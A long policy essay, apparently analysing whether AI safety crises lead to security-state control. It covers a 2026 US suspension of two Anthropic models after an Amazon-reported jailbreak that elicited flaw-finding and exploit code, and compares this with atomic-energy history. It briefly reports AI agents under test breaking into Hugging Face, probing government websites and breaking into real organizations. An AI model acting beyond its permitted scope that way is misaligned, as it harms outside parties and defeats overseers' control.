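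Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control. Bessent later said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would check it.

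Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported. He gave no details or dates. At the summit, he had said he opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology.

UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gave the 27th as the date for the exchange due by November, but there seems to be no public account of whether the United States and China met. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that they have not said who will staff the warning channel or what will happen after a warning.

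So far diplomacy hasn't reduced the pressure for security measures. The chip rule came out three days before the summit, and China threatened to retaliate. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* notes that Bessent's and Rubio's own departments helped draft the latest restrictions.

The talks could still make domestic rules more useful. An American official can't warn Beijing about an escaped model unless the developer has told the government, and can't compare testing methods unless somebody in the government tests models. A public law could give CAISI the jobs of receiving developers' reports and testing models. The other likely source of warnings is Emil Michael's reporting system for the Super Intelligence Force. If the US relies on that system for its warnings to Beijing, cooperation with China will depend on a defence official.

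### Telling the two causes apart

New security controls should follow Chinese advances if rivalry drives them, or accidents, break-ins and failed safeguards in American labs if domestic dangers do. The record since 2025 is long enough only for a rough comparison.

| Measure | Main target | Foreign concern | Domestic trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Foreign buyers of chips, holders of model weights | Competition with strategic rivals | None obvious |
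| Threats against Anthropic, February 2026 | An American lab | Little | A contract dispute |
| Letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | An American lab | Use by Chinese or Russian military intelligence | A report that users could get round the model's safeguards |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | American labs | Not prominent | Its first case was a test model that submitted visa applications |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Chinese companies | Chinese use of American chips abroad | None obvious |

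Fears about China prompted the measures aimed mainly at foreigners, while those aimed at American labs have mostly had domestic triggers. This counts against the objection, because the lesser-evil argument is about who controls American labs. However, this pattern rests on only five measures. Trump said in November that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, and if that became a binding rule, rivalry would be restricting American companies directly.

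The June letter is the most informative case because both causes were present. Commerce lifted its restrictions within weeks, after working with Anthropic on the model, although China was presumably as much of a rival as before. That suggests officials were worried about foreign use of this particular model and were satisfied by domestic technical work, which a civilian regulator could also have supervised.

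There is also little sign that a burdensome rule leads to emergency control. The rule would have to slow American companies noticeably, and officials would have to blame it for Chinese gains and then take over the labs instead of simply repealing it. So far Trump has chosen repeal. Rivalry may well override a domestic rule by giving politicians a reason to drop it. The country would then face its next crisis without the institutions that supporters of early regulation wanted.

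The next year may provide a better test. Unnamed sources expect Z.AI's delayed flagship model in early 2027 or later and Moonshot's around the middle of the year. If either matches the best American models and Washington responds by taking over decisions inside American labs, the objection will look much stronger. If the chip rule holds China back and officials tighten their control of American labs anyway, rivalry can't be the main cause. Official explanations will be a poor guide, since any government can mention China. What happened in the weeks before a restriction, and what a company has to do to get it lifted, will be more useful evidence.

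## Do existing institutions shape how governments respond to an AI crisis?

When a new AI model alarms officials, they may have only hours to decide what to do. According to step 3 of the lesser-evil argument, they will use the powers, plans and staff they already have. If so, a country that builds civilian institutions early should respond differently from one that doesn't. If officials instead do what they like and find a legal excuse afterwards, early institutions won't make much difference. Research on earlier crises mostly supports step 3. In June 2026 the US government forced two frontier models off the market, which provides a new test of it.

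### Why old ideas do well in emergencies

The political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) why governments suddenly adopt ideas they have ignored for years. In his account, officials notice problems, specialists work on proposals and the political mood changes, all more or less independently. Occasionally the three come together and open a "policy window", which usually closes too quickly for unfinished proposals to be adopted. Kingdon also noticed that people with a favourite proposal wait for a problem to attach it to, so a government may respond to a new danger with a measure written for an earlier one.

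Disasters often open these windows. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) calls a disaster a "focusing event" if it is sudden, fairly rare and harmful, and if the public and officials learn of it at almost the same time. His comparison of earthquakes and hurricanes bears directly on step 3. In the United States, an organized community of scientists and engineers brought Congress ideas for reducing damage from future earthquakes. Hurricane policy had no comparable group, and after hurricanes Congress talked mostly about relief money.

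In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the American government grew sharply during the two world wars and the Depression and shrank afterward, but never to the size it would have been without these crises. He called this a ratchet. Some emergency laws stayed in force, and people got used to a government that did more.

The USA PATRIOT Act fits all three accounts fairly well. President George W. Bush signed it on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September. That was too little time to write such a long and technical law from scratch, and much of it came from earlier proposals. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the Clinton administration had asked for wider wiretapping powers, including easier "roving" taps that follow a suspect from one phone to another. Congress left most of them out of the law it passed in 1996. The 2001 Act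 gave intelligence investigators their own power to use roving taps.

Congress set sixteen of the surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. The other two did not lapse until March 2020. Officials had used one of those two to collect Americans' phone records in bulk.

An episode from 2001 counts against the argument for setting up institutions early, because House leaders bypassed a civilian committee that had already finished its own proposal. The House Judiciary Committee wrote a more cautious bill than the administration wanted and approved it by 36 votes to 0. House leaders then replaced its text with one much closer to what the administration wanted, and members voted on the new version the same day.

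### What the United States had prepared by 2024

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how well the federal government could detect and handle three emergencies: an AI system that speeds up AI research escapes human control, a foreign power steals a model's weights, and users get around the safeguards of a publicly released model and use it to develop biological weapons.

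Wasil and colleagues found that the government had few of the things it would need in an AI emergency. AI risks did not appear in the National Preparedness Report, the government's review of how ready the country is for disasters. In the paper's first scenario, worried employees at an AI company don't know whom in government to tell. The paper recommended a hotline with staff who could recognize an AI emergency, regular interviews with people at the labs, resident inspectors, a dedicated response unit, regular drills, and a clear division of work between departments. It also called for written plans with "triggers" that set out in advance which findings called for which response.

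The events of June 2026 were close to the third scenario, but with cyberattacks in place of biological weapons. By then CAISI was testing models before release, but the government still had no published triggers.

### From a voluntary order to a compulsory one

Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, 60 days to set up a voluntary scheme. Developers could let the government examine a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got it. The NSA's director would decide which models were covered, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. The three agencies only had to consult the Commerce Department, which runs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), on the scheme.

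Trump had cancelled a stricter version of the executive order more than a week earlier because he thought it might hurt American competitiveness. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that some people in the negotiations wanted to make testing compulsory. David Sacks and White House economic adviser Ryan Baasch successfully pushed for a clause against licensing.

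Sacks then said that the order "expressly forbids" a licensing regime, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). The clause states only that nothing in its section authorizes mandatory licensing of new models. Officials can't cite that section as their authority, but they can still use another law, and a later clause leaves every department's existing legal powers intact. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a LessWrong post, argued that the scheme was compulsory in practice because any lab acting in its own interest would take part.

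A week later, on Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the general public and had classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organizations that would use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. Before the launch, the US government, the UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

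Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around those safeguards (a "jailbreak") and told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else. They told him to speak to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about every company's frontier models, not only Anthropic's. The warning about a possible national emergency thus reached the government partly by chance, two years after Wasil and colleagues had recommended a hotline.

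The two sides describe Friday 12 June differently. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source at Anthropic who said that officials called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* cites Politico's report that senior officials, including Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, had spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Sacks said that Amodei had refused to act and that the administration issued the order reluctantly.

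Lutnick's is-informed letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. It threatened criminal penalties if Anthropic let foreign nationals use either model without a licence, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it had cut off all users worldwide by 10 p.m.

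The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. The administration had approved a list of 111 organizations to receive Mythos, many of them abroad, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecoms company, of having ties to China. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also traces the order partly to worries about China. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cautions that reports of a China-linked group using Mythos rested on a single source, and adds that Anthropic said the government had never raised the matter.

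If the Post is right, this fits Kingdon's pattern almost exactly, because the NSA already had its solution and Amazon's report supplied a problem to attach it to. But the jailbreak was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because the public didn't know about it until Anthropic announced the shutdown. Officials set the 90-minute deadline themselves, when no voters were demanding action that Friday.

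### How the order ended

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks were deadlocked by Tuesday. In an open letter dated 14 June, more than 120 security and technology professionals asked the government to lift the controls and adopt a new process for assessing AI risks (PYMNTS, *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*). On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5. The list included more than 100 companies and agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), and Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time" (Axios, 2026, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*). Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

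The dispute over the jailbreak was mostly about how much it added to what criminals could already do. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tested, at least eight in all, could write the same demonstration code, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Sacks, by contrast, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

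Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. But the classifier also makes Fable refuse harmless programming requests more often. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which was preparing to go public and badly needed its best product back. But if CAISI did think well of the original safeguards, the technical case for withdrawing Fable was weak. The new classifier may have mattered mainly because it gave officials a respectable reason to stop.

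Hoefer explains how both sides could be reasoning sensibly. A government can restrict a model because it adds to what attackers can already do, or because it has a dangerous ability, even if attackers can already get that ability elsewhere. Anthropic was arguing from the first standard. The second is much easier to administer but covers almost every frontier model. Hoefer still thinks its critics dismiss it too quickly, because a government can't take back an ability that has already spread. He thinks the government had enough capacity to test models but lacked a published standard for which findings lead to which restrictions.

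Anthropic then began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily others can find it. These criteria are sensible, but the companies were writing the standard for judging their own products.

### Whether export law allowed it

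Commerce relied on a section of the 2018 export statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on its regulation about diversion to foreign military intelligence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it odd that an order covering foreigners of every nationality cited a regulation that concerns a short list of countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick also didn't say which military-intelligence use he had in mind.

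The bigger difficulty is that there may have been no export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if there is a "release" of the technology. Fable's users send questions over the internet and receive answers, but they don't see the model's weights or code. Commerce said in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology doesn't count as a release, consistent with its older opinions on internet software. If using Fable isn't a release either, Commerce had no authority to keep it from foreigners living in the United States.

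Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by distillation, so access amounts to release. The Harvard essay answers by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering software. Export rules distinguish source code, which programmers write and read, from object code, which computers run. An engineer can, with much work, reconstruct source code from object code, yet the rules do not treat showing object code to a foreigner in America as an export. The comparison suggests that access to a model should not count as release just because users can distill it.

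Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government and thinks it had at least a plausible legal framework this time, unlike when it called Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled product, so Fable's answers might count if they helped somebody build a hacking tool. Fable clearly releases its answers to the user. But the letter restricted the models themselves, and as Mayer Brown points out, it didn't identify any controlled product that the models were needed for. A ban on all foreign use would then depend on showing that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which was in dispute.

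In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless makes the best general argument for Commerce, which is that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is just the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. That may be a good reason for Congress to include models in export controls, but the House's January vote for the remote-access bill suggests that many members thought the law didn't yet cover remote use.

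On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions about the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the statute sets out for emerging technologies, what evidence it had, and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one for an is-informed letter (S&P Global, 2026). When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said assessing models was CAISI's job.

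An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The order was withdrawn a week later, which may leave the court with little to decide. If so, the main legal question would remain open, and another official could send a similar letter.

### What the episode supports

The evidence on legal powers supports step 3 of the lesser-evil argument. Officials wanted Fable off the market, but no statute let them order that, so they used one that restricts sales to foreigners. The journalist Shakeel Hashim argues in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* that officials knew Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing the models for everyone.

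Using a power made for other purposes also did damage that a purpose-built power could have avoided. Read literally, the order barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from accessing the model they were supposed to repair. It also cut off access to Mythos for organizations using it to fix their software, although the jailbreak exploited a flaw in Fable's safeguards. CEPA, a Washington think tank, concludes that the order ended up hurting cyber defenders.

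Step 3 is less well supported when it comes to plans. The government had a plan, which Trump had signed ten days earlier, but it was unfinished and voluntary by design, and officials ignored it when Anthropic said no. CAISI's testing staff were also available, and the government had tested Fable before its release, but this didn't prevent the order. The staff became useful only once both sides wanted to end the dispute.

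As for step 4, the response was certainly hasty. Lutnick's letter came little more than a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent. Commerce meant the letter to be confidential, but Anthropic announced its contents within hours and Bloomberg published the text four days later. The order was legally easy to reverse, but Kannegieter argues that the damage to foreign customers' trust will last much longer, and points to a Japanese lab that now advertises a model "without the risk of export controls".

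Some of the government's gains also outlasted the order, much as Higgs would expect. Anthropic promised officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff, computing power for government tests, and dedicated teams for shared priorities. When a congressman asked Kessler in July whether the government could make the next lab come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if they didn't follow the path in the June executive order. This leaves companies considerably less free to decline the voluntary scheme, even without a new law.

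Hashim calls the result the worst kind of licensing regime because it is arbitrary, was imposed after release, and has no agreed tests or thresholds. He supports government oversight of truly dangerous models but objects to the process. In Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, another supporter of oversight calls export control the "least answerable instrument" the government had. Anthropic, which wants a statutory process for blocking unsafe models, took the same view.

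The R Street Institute, which generally opposes AI licensing, sees the same events as a warning about preclearance itself. It describes the June letter as the mandatory preclearance that the executive order had disclaimed, and compares it with the red tape that the administration's AI plan promised to remove. Its strongest point is that the letter sets a precedent, so any later administration can use the same tool against any inconvenient company without demonstrating actual harm.

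R Street's objection to arbitrary power is convincing, but a statutory regulator wouldn't have to act arbitrarily. And the clause against licensing that Sacks won didn't protect Anthropic for even two weeks.

The episode also did not involve a security takeover, which is an important part of the story that supporters of the lesser-evil argument tell. The NSA may have wanted the order, but Lutnick, a civilian secretary, signed it using a security power, and the procedure didn't require the Defense Department's agreement. A civilian testing body then helped to end the order.

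### Would a statutory regulator have changed anything?

If Congress had created an AI agency in 2025 with the power to recall a dangerous model under published criteria, Amazon's researchers would have known where to send their report. The agency's staff could have tried the same prompts on other models, as Anthropic did, and might have finished in days. They might then have ordered Anthropic to fix the classifier by a certain date while Fable stayed on sale. Even if they had suspended Fable, they would have had no obvious reason to take Mythos away from its selected users.

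But the agency would have had no control over export law, so Lutnick could have sent the same letter if the White House disliked its decision. Some of the officials' reported worries were about which foreign organizations had Mythos, a question that a safety regulator wouldn't normally decide. The government also had a grudge against Anthropic, which no safety agency could have removed. Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon.

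The officials' behaviour gives some reason to think a regulator would have mattered. They spent hours asking Anthropic to act voluntarily before they used the export law, and they withdrew the order once Anthropic changed its safeguards. An agency's published finding would also have made the order harder to defend. In June Lutnick could say Fable was dangerous without contradicting any official assessment. With a regulator, he would have had to explain to Congress and perhaps a judge why he was overruling the government's own experts.

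Critics of regulation can argue that having an agency could lead to a worse outcome. A president who controls the agency's leadership might tell it to recall the model. The recall would then have a firm basis in statute, and Anthropic would have a weaker case than it had against Commerce. The risk would depend on how hard it was to dismiss the agency's head and how precisely Congress had written the criteria.

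A regulator would probably have made the June order narrower, shorter and somewhat less likely. This supports the case for regulation as a source of accountability more than the hope that it would prevent security control. During the same period, OpenAI let the government preview GPT-5.6 and limited the first release when officials asked, so it never received a letter. The two companies may therefore have been treated differently as much because of their willingness to cooperate as because of the institutions in place.

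### The agents that broke out

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for much of the AI industry. METR, an independent testing organization, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites.

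The Commerce Department doesn't seem to have issued an export order in response to any of this. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating the leading labs. According to Axios, that investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack, so the disclosure can't have prompted it. The White House chose the voluntary Accord, and then the Super Intelligence Force.

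The government reacted less forcefully to real intrusions than it had to a disputed jailbreak. This is partly because of the powers available to officials. Export law lets them restrict a product with foreign users, but a licence requirement for foreigners doesn't address an agent that escapes from an American company's test. OpenAI also paused some of its own training, so there was less for the government to order. Favouritism may have played a part too, since Sam Altman sat beside Trump at the G7 summit in June while Anthropic's models were still offline. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic seems not to have received an order either after admitting to three break-ins.

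In both cases, security officials gained more from decisions the White House had time to consider than from the emergency. Advisers had argued over and redrafted the executive order of 2 June, which let the NSA's director decide which models needed special attention. The task force that put an intelligence chief in charge of AI policy came almost three months after the Hugging Face attack. The White House gave the security agencies much of their new influence in 2026 fairly calmly, whereas people who make the lesser-evil argument expect panic to give those agencies control of AI.

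## What happened to civilian control of atomic energy

In 1946 the US Congress transferred control of atomic energy from the Army to a civilian commission. This is the closest historical test of the lesser-evil argument, because Americans were debating whether soldiers or civilians should direct a frightening new technology, and they expected the first institution to shape everything that followed. Within ten years the commission had built thousands of nuclear weapons, kept most of its work secret, and removed its most famous adviser as a security risk.

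The standard account of the early years is *The New World* (1962) by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson. Hewlett was the Atomic Energy Commission's chief historian, so he could read its classified files. "The President and the Bomb" advises readers to treat Hewlett's histories as a "first draft", because by his own account commission officials could change them. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, has since told more of the story in the book *Restricted Data* (2021) and a blog of the same name.

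### The Army's bill and the scientists

The Army had run the Manhattan Project, and after the war its lawyers drafted a bill to govern atomic energy. Under the bill, a commission of nine part-time members would leave the daily work to a full-time administrator and a deputy. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it in October 1945, and President Truman asked Congress to support it. May's committee held one day of hearings, on 9 October, and the main witnesses included General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project. The committee reopened the hearings on 18 October after scientists protested.

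In his message, Truman presented the May–Johnson bill as a move towards civilian control. But The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains that some senators saw ways the bill could let the military keep its influence. For instance, civilians would normally hold the two powerful full-time posts, but the bill allowed military officers to hold them. It also set long prison terms for breaking the commission's security rules.

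Many younger scientists had worked under Army security during the war and didn't want to continue under it in peacetime. Leo Szilard, the physicist who had helped write Einstein's 1939 letter, and colleagues from Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos went to Washington to lobby against the Army's bill. They explained nuclear physics to senators and wrote to newspapers. Some of the most eminent scientists disagreed with them. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, at first supported the bill because he wanted research to start again quickly.

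The campaign worked within about three months. Truman withdrew his support, and Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, introduced a rival bill on 20 December. He wanted five full-time civilian commissioners, civilian custody of the bombs and wide freedom for research. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Groves thought the bill's security provisions were weak and the military's role too small. He also wanted the military to keep the bombs, and he thought better people would serve as commissioners if the job were part-time.

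### The Canadian spy case

Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected on 5 September 1945 with documents about Soviet spying, according to Legion Magazine's *Agents of influence*. The story became public in February 1946, while McMahon's committee was still working on his bill, and Canada arrested a group of suspects. By 21 February British intelligence was receiving reports from New York on the press reaction, according to a file at the UK National Archives. One of the spies, the British physicist Alan Nunn May, had given the Soviets samples of uranium.

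The case helped people who wanted a larger role for the armed forces. In March Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican who had earlier helped stop the Army's bill, proposed a military board that could involve itself in anything it thought relevant to "the common defense and security", which could have meant nearly all of the commission's work. McMahon cast the committee's only vote against it. After scientists, churches and women's groups organized tens of thousands of letters of protest, Vandenberg agreed to limit the board to "military applications".

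Nobody organized a comparable campaign for openness. According to Restricted Data's *Liminal 1946* (2013), the April changes added both the military committee and a "draconian" secrecy provision. Congress also renamed one section of McMahon's bill from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information". In the summer the House added FBI investigations of everyone with access to nuclear secrets, and passed the bill by 265 votes to 79. Negotiators from the two chambers removed most of the House's other changes, and Truman signed the Act on 1 August.

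The spy scandal was a securitizing move, casting atomic energy as a matter of national security, and the public half accepted it. Voters wrote letters opposing control by generals, but openness was much harder to defend while newspapers were full of stories about Soviet agents. The scientists therefore won civilian control of the commission but not the freedom to discuss its work. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*, Congress continued the Manhattan Project's "comprehensive, rigid controls", as one would expect if frightened legislators fall back on existing rules.

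### What Congress passed

| | May–Johnson bill | McMahon's first bill | The Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Nine part-time commissioners and a powerful administrator | Five full-time civilians | Five full-time civilians |
| Armed forces | Officers could hold the top posts | No formal role | A liaison committee, and an officer in charge of the weapons division |
| Information | Strict security rules | Wide freedom for research | Nuclear data secret unless the commission releases it |

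The final law, the U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946), opens with a list of peaceful aims such as public welfare, free competition and world peace, but makes them all secondary to the "paramount objective" of keeping the country safe. The commissioners had a good deal of protection, since the Senate had to confirm them and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

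The commission had to consult the Military Liaison Committee about bombs, the supply of nuclear material for military research, secrecy, and anything else the committee considered military. The committee could not veto a decision, but it could take an objection to the Secretary of War or the Navy, who could take it to the president for a final ruling. Although this formal power was fairly modest, it always gave the armed forces a way round the commissioners.

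Congress also created a government monopoly. Only the commission could own "fissionable material", meaning plutonium, enriched uranium and anything similar, and it owned all the plants that could make enough for a bomb. Private contractors could run those plants under government inspection. Anyone who invented something useful for producing the material or making nuclear weapons had to describe it to the commission within 60 days. Nobody could patent an invention useful only for those purposes.

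The secrecy rule was the most unusual part of the 1946 Act. Officials normally make information secret by deciding that a particular document is dangerous and stamping it. Under the Act, "restricted data" included all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using it to generate power, except what the commission decided it could safely publish. Wellerstein points out in Restricted Data's *About the blog* that the definition was deliberately broad and also covered data the government hadn't created. A physicist who worked out a bomb design on her own would have produced a state secret. Lawyers call such information "born secret". For the worst offences, committed with intent to injure the United States, a jury could recommend death.

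### Who held the bombs

The commission took over from the Army at the start of 1947, when the country had about ten bombs. In 1948 Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked Truman to give the armed forces custody of the bombs. He refused because he didn't want a lieutenant colonel deciding when to drop one. Civilians held almost the entire stockpile for most of Truman's presidency, which is probably the best evidence that McMahon's victory made a practical difference.

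Civilian control did not last. In April 1951, during the Korean War, Truman let the Air Force take custody of the nuclear parts of nine bombs. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the military had custody of nearly every nuclear weapon from the Eisenhower administration onwards. Changes in weapon design also contributed. The early bombs had removable cores that civilians could lock up separately, but by the late 1950s the core was usually sealed inside the weapon, so a separate civilian guard made much less sense.

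Civilian custody of the weapons could end without a repeal because it had always depended on the president wanting it. McMahon's Act let him order the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces "from time to time", and Congress hardly changed that section when it rewrote the law in 1954. The military still needed the president's authority to use the bombs, whether he gave the order himself or delegated it, so an elected civilian remained in charge in the most important sense. But the commission no longer physically kept the weapons from the generals.

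The commission's independent advice fared no better. In October 1949, soon after the first Soviet atomic test, its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The commissioners agreed by three votes to two. McMahon, who by then chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, pressed hard for the new bomb, and in January 1950 Truman ordered work on it to go ahead. The public learned of the argument partly because Edwin Johnson, the senator who had sponsored the Army's bill, mentioned the weapon on television.

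Supporters of civilian oversight can take some comfort from this, since an Army administrator might never have sent the president a recommendation against a bigger bomb. But the debate lasted three months, almost entirely in secret, so the dissenting commissioners couldn't appeal to the many voters who had written letters in 1946. McMahon's change of sides is also a warning against relying on legislators for restraint. His committee mostly wanted more weapons, even though it had a level of access to nuclear secrets that few congressional committees have had on any subject.

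### Secrecy and loyalty under civilians

The secrecy system soon protected the commission from embarrassment as well as the country from spies. An April 1947 memorandum told staff to classify documents about experiments on human beings if publication might hurt public opinion or lead to lawsuits. In December 1949 the plant at Hanford, in Washington State, released radioactive iodine into the air to test ways of detecting Soviet plutonium production, and people who lived downwind did not find out until 1986.

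Loyalty checks also spread to students who would never see secret information. Congress had told the FBI to report on the "character, associations, and loyalty" of the commission's employees and of anyone with access to restricted data. In 1949 newspapers discovered that a communist student was doing unclassified physics research on a commission fellowship. Congress responded by requiring FBI checks for all students who held these fellowships.

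The most famous case is Oppenheimer's. He had left-wing friends and relatives, which the Army knew when it hired him, and he had made powerful enemies by opposing the hydrogen bomb. In November 1953 William Borden, until recently the chief aide to McMahon's committee, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance, and a three-man board heard the case in April and May 1954. The board read FBI files that Oppenheimer's lawyers weren't allowed to see. The FBI also listened to his conversations with those lawyers and passed reports to Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman.

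The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commissioners upheld the decision by four to one on 29 June 1954, a day before his contract would have expired. Strauss's opinion relied on defects of "character" and on "associations", two of the three tests that Congress had written into the 1946 Act. In 2022 the Energy Secretary, Jennifer Granholm, cancelled the decision because the process had been unfair.

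The commissioners who made the final decision were all civilians applying a civilian statute. Some of the pressure came from the Air Force and the FBI, but the commission could have resisted it, and one commissioner, the physicist Henry Smyth, did. Any agency with sole responsibility for the country's most dangerous secrets has strong reasons to guard them, because its officials will be blamed if a spy gets through. The scientists of 1945 had mistakenly assumed that strict secrecy was a military habit, so they expected that removing the Army would solve most of the problem.

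### Private industry, and the end of the commission

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (U.S. Congress, 1954) let private companies build and own reactors under licence. It also provided for hearings and judicial review, so outsiders had some way to challenge licensing decisions. The act kept the Military Liaison Committee and the restricted data category, although the commission could now share more restricted data with industry. The government continued to own the nuclear fuel until 1964.

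The commission now had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety, and it took promotion more seriously. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission's reading of a new environmental law made "a mockery" of the law. The court could rule only because opponents of a power station in Maryland were able to sue, which they could never have done over a bomb factory.

Congress abolished the commission in 1974. EBSCO's *Atomic Energy Commission Is Established* describes how the commission's work went to separate regulatory and research bodies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing civilian reactors, and the weapons work went to a research agency that soon became part of the Energy Department.

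It took the United States 28 years to get a nuclear regulator that didn't also produce what it regulated, and that regulator has no authority over warheads. Many of the choices made in 1946 still stand. A civilian department builds the bombs, and nuclear information is secret by default. The courts have never settled whether the government can own an idea that a private citizen works out alone. They came close in 1979, when the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb based on unclassified sources. According to the encyclopedia article *Born secret*, a court dismissed the case as moot before there was a definitive ruling.

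Export control has a similar history. Congress passed the first peacetime export-control law in 1949 and gave the job to the civilian Commerce Department. In a book, the historians Mario Daniels and John Krige argue that Cold War security drove the law from the start. A review in Phenomenal World disputes this, noting that Truman also wanted to hold down prices at home and that the fight that nearly defeated the bill was about edible fats and oils. By 1951, during the Korean War, Congress was using export controls explicitly against the Soviet Union. If the review is right, a civilian power meant partly to fight inflation became a security power within about two years. Seventy-five years later, the Commerce Department used a descendant of the 1949 law against Anthropic.

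These histories support the lesser-evil argument's premise that early institutions last. They also show that a civilian institution can spend decades doing the security state's work. The secrecy rules Congress wrote in 1946 affected people's lives more than whether the commissioners were civilians or military officers.
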